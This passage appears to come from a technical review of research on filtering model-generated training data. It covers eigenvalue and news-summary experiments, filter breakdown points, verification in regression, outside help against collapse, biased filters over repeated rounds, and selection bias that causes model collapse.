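Feng and colleagues began with a problem that has exact answers, computing the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). They trained a small transformer on 200,000 solved examples and counted a prediction as correct if its total error was below 1%.

Beam search then produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the model's most probable candidate was correct for only 19.2%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, was correct for 20.2%. Even when the candidates included a correct answer, the model usually did not give it the highest probability.

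They next trained new transformers on up to 10 million generated examples, using filters of different accuracy. Each filter used the true eigenvalues and kept every correct example, but let through a fixed share of the wrong ones. Without a filter, a transformer trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, was still worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. On a conference poster, Feng and colleagues report that accuracy within a 2% tolerance rose from 67% to 95% when they generated 12 million examples and kept only the fifth that were correct.

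The students outperformed the generator once the filter's breakdown point reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues say this is close to the generator's error rate, which is what their theory predicts. But the generator was 20% accurate, so its error rate was 80%. At a breakdown point of 0.65, the filter keeps 54% of the wrong examples, so only about a third of the examples it keeps are correct. Evidently, correct examples can help here even when they are a minority, probably because the wrong numerical answers differ from one another and many are close to the right answer.

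The benefit also depends on the student's starting point. In a related test with a 2% tolerance, Feng and colleagues used a million examples, each apparently the best of 50 candidates. A new model trained on them reached 84.0%, while the generator improved only from about 66% to 74.1%. A model that started at 93% fell to 87.3% because the selected data was worse than what it had already learned.

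### News summaries

The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with human summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 12.5% of them, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new copies of Llama 2 on 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries. They compared three filters with random selection.

The oracle filter kept the summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores against the human ones. A student trained on the top 12.5% beat one trained on all the human summaries. The oracle needs the human summaries, so this result is an upper bound and not a practical method. ROUGE-1 was used both to select the data and to score the student, so metric interference may account for part of the gain.

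Another filter kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity under the generator itself, and the model trained on them beat the generator. The last filter used perplexity under a Llama 3 model that Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the whole dataset. This model wrote better summaries than the generator, but selecting with it worked about as well as selecting at random.

The generator's confidence may have helped in the news experiment, though it didn't with eigenvalues, because the filter could select inputs as well as outputs. With eigenvalues, it could only select among answers for the same matrix. With news, it could favor articles that were easy for the generator. The generator had not been trained on seven eighths of the articles, and Feng and colleagues argue that these new articles added information and changed the mix of inputs, which allowed the student to surpass the generator.

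However, new articles can't explain why self-selection beat random selection, because random selection drew on the same articles. The advantage must come from which examples the filter picked. Feng and colleagues suggest that the filter favoured examples that are easy to learn from, which gives good results with little data.

They attribute Llama 3's poor performance to its weaker correlation with Llama 2, which had written the summaries. Llama 3 may have given some summaries a low probability because it would have worded them differently, not because they were bad. A model that writes good summaries therefore doesn't necessarily select them well. The filters' breakdown points tracked their students' results well, so a developer can judge a filter before paying for any training by estimating $\phi$ and $\psi$ on a sample of checked examples.

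### Filters that share the generator's errors

In the two-class theory, a filter's value depends on its own accuracy and on how much its errors overlap with the generator's. Suppose the generator mislabels 30% of the emails. The filter also labels every email and keeps the ones where the two labels agree.

| Filter | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 30%, independently of the generator | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
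| Wrong on 40%, independently of the generator | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong on 30%, but repeats 80% of the generator's errors | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| The generator itself | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A less accurate filter can work better than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the generator's and the more accurate filter shares most of them. A generator used to filter its own labels removes nothing, because its predictions match all of them.

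A confidence filter can do better than the last row because it also uses the generator's confidence, but it still keeps every confident error. At a threshold of 0.9, Qwen3-4B's confidence filter would have kept 69% of its trivia answers, though only 54% of all its answers were correct. It would have kept at least 15 of every 46 wrong answers, so $\psi$ is at least 0.33. Even if it kept every correct answer, its breakdown point would be at most about 0.75. Better calibration alone would not help, since $\phi$ and $\psi$ depend only on which examples pass.

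In the news experiment, Llama 3 was the less correlated filter and did worse, which seems to contradict the table. But the filters there ranked whole summaries by perplexity instead of giving their own answers, so Llama 3's lower correlation probably reflected differences in style as well as judgement.

### Perfect filters and uniform outputs

Even a filter that can check answers against the truth helps little if the generator's outputs hardly vary. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows this for linear regression, using a filter that accepts a generated answer if it is within a distance $\delta$ of the true one.

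Suppose the true function is $y = x$, the model has learned $y = 0.9x$, and the filter accepts errors of up to 0.5. If the model always outputs its best guess, the filter keeps only answers for inputs up to 5. These all lie on the line $y = 0.9x$, so retraining on them reproduces the same model. If the model adds random noise to its answers, it will sometimes answer 9.8 instead of 9 for $x = 10$. The filter keeps these more accurate answers, and retraining on them moves the model closer to $y = x$.

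Sheen and Zhou prove that filtering can shrink the error inherited from the starting model roughly in proportion to $(\delta/\text{noise})^4$. This requires the student to update all its parameters, the noise to be large compared with both $\delta$ and the starting model's typical error, and enough examples to pass the filter. Too much noise makes the student worse again. If the student updates only some of its parameters, a tighter filter can increase the error, partly because fewer examples pass.

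A confidence filter tends to discard these lucky answers. The model in the example assigns the highest probability to 9 for $x = 10$, so an answer of 9.8 gets a lower confidence score even though it is closer to the truth.

### How little outside help is enough

If the generator never produces a correct answer to some question, no filter can find one. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues prove that a small amount of outside help can fix this. Each round of their method has three steps:

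1. The model answers every question several times, and a perfect check keeps a correct answer if there is one.
2. An outside helper, such as a person, answers the questions that the model got wrong every time. At least a share $\beta$ of these answers must be correct, but nobody has to know which.
3. The next model trains on everything collected so far. The helper's answers from each round have a small total weight $\alpha$.

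If the model answers each question often enough, its error rate falls to $\varepsilon$ with high probability after

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds. With a helper who is right only 10% of the time, and with $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.05$, 58 rounds are enough to reach an error rate of 5%.

The method works because the helper solves at least a share $\beta$ of the remaining questions in every round. Once a correct answer is in the data, the model reproduces it often enough for repeated sampling to find it, and the check then adds more copies to the data. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be above zero, because otherwise a model that starts with only wrong answers cannot learn the right ones.

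The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the check never errs, that the student exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in its data, and that the helper keeps getting a share $\beta$ right even when only the hardest questions are left. It also covers only the training questions.

To test the method, Amin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on 7,000 school mathematics problems and checked its answers against an answer key.

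| Training data | Rounds | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9% |
| Own solutions, unfiltered | 5 | 15.3% |
| Own correct solutions | 5 | 37.1% |
| Own correct solutions and the helper's | 5 | 44.6% |
| Human solutions | 1 | 36.9% |

The filter alone recovered all of the loss by the usual formula, although its student had five rounds of training and the student with human solutions had one. The helper was the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the problems the student had failed, so its contribution came from extra sampling and the answer key, not from greater ability. When the helper worked on randomly chosen problems instead, accuracy was 42.0%. On a set of 374 programming problems, filtering again beat training on human solutions, but adding the helper made no clear difference on new problems.

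A confidence filter is a poor substitute for the perfect check because it accepts wrong answers when the model is confident in them, and those questions never reach the helper.

### Repeated filtering with a biased filter

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a fixed but imperfect filter is used round after round. In their linear regression model, the filter has its own estimate of the true parameters and accepts answers close enough to what that estimate predicts. Its only output is yes or no.

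One round of training on filtered data can improve the student if the filter's estimate of the truth is accurate enough and enough examples pass. Filtering removes some of the random error in the starting model but adds some of the filter's bias. Over many rounds, the student converges to the filter's estimate, whether or not it is correct, and a stricter filter only makes this happen faster.

Suppose the true value is 10, the filter's estimate is 9, and the model's initial estimate is 13. If each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the filter's, the model's estimate moves to 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows toward 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have a better model than one who continued. If the model had started at 10.5, with an error smaller than the filter's bias, many rounds of filtering would leave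 it worse than it started.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs lie along fixed perpendicular directions with equal numbers of accepted examples along each, and that the number of accepted examples grows without limit. Experiments with images of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained a generator on 500 images and retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a filter rated most realistic. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, a standard measure of distance from real images fell to 21.17. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 reached 17.56, so the filtered generator gained much of the benefit of the larger dataset. Filters trained on fewer images brought smaller gains or made the generator worse.

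In a test on news summaries, a small language model trained on filtered data improved over several rounds and then levelled off, while one trained on unfiltered data stayed near its initial score. The filter was again an oracle, and it used ROUGE-1, the same metric used to score the trained model.

A generator that filters its own answers has no separate estimate to shift them toward. If it keeps the answers closest to its own prediction, the average answer is the same as before filtering. This fits Nakamura and colleagues' result that filtering by perplexity never raised OLMo-2's benchmark average above its starting level.

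### Filters with narrow reference data

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error combines quality and variety in a single number, so a filter can look harmless in their model while removing rare cases. Qiao, Du and colleagues studied this danger in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026). They looked at organisations such as hospitals, which may hold only a small, unrepresentative part of the relevant data and judge generated examples by their similarity to it.

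In their theory, the data follows a multivariate normal distribution, and in every round the filter keeps a fixed share of the generated examples closest to a single ideal point. The variance then shrinks to zero even if all earlier data, including the original real data, stays in the training set. Without the filter, keeping the earlier data would prevent this collapse. The proof also requires the model to start close enough to the ideal point and stay near it.

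Simulations with other distributions gave similar results. After 200 rounds with all earlier data kept, the spread was 95% to 104% of its original value without a filter and below 15% with one.

Qiao and colleagues tested filters for image generators over ten rounds of filtering, giving ten parties unevenly mixed reference images. Two of three existing filters did worse than random selection on everyday objects and animals, but all three did better than random selection on faces, probably because even an unrepresentative set of faces shows what faces in general look like. Combining information from several parties' references, without exchanging the images themselves, beat random selection on all three image sets.

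They also tested a text filter by fine-tuning Llama 2 on news summaries and selecting generated summaries by their ROUGE scores against technology articles only. On other topics, the student trained on the selected summaries did worse than one trained on randomly selected summaries, and the gap appeared early and persisted.

A confidence filter has no outside reference and favours the outputs to which the generator already assigns the highest probability. If the data follows a one-dimensional bell curve, keeping the most probable half keeps the values nearest the middle and cuts the variance to about 14% of its original value in one round. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because this filter's ideal point moves with the model. Text may also behave differently from the bell curve, since the low-perplexity texts were the most varied of the three groups in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment.
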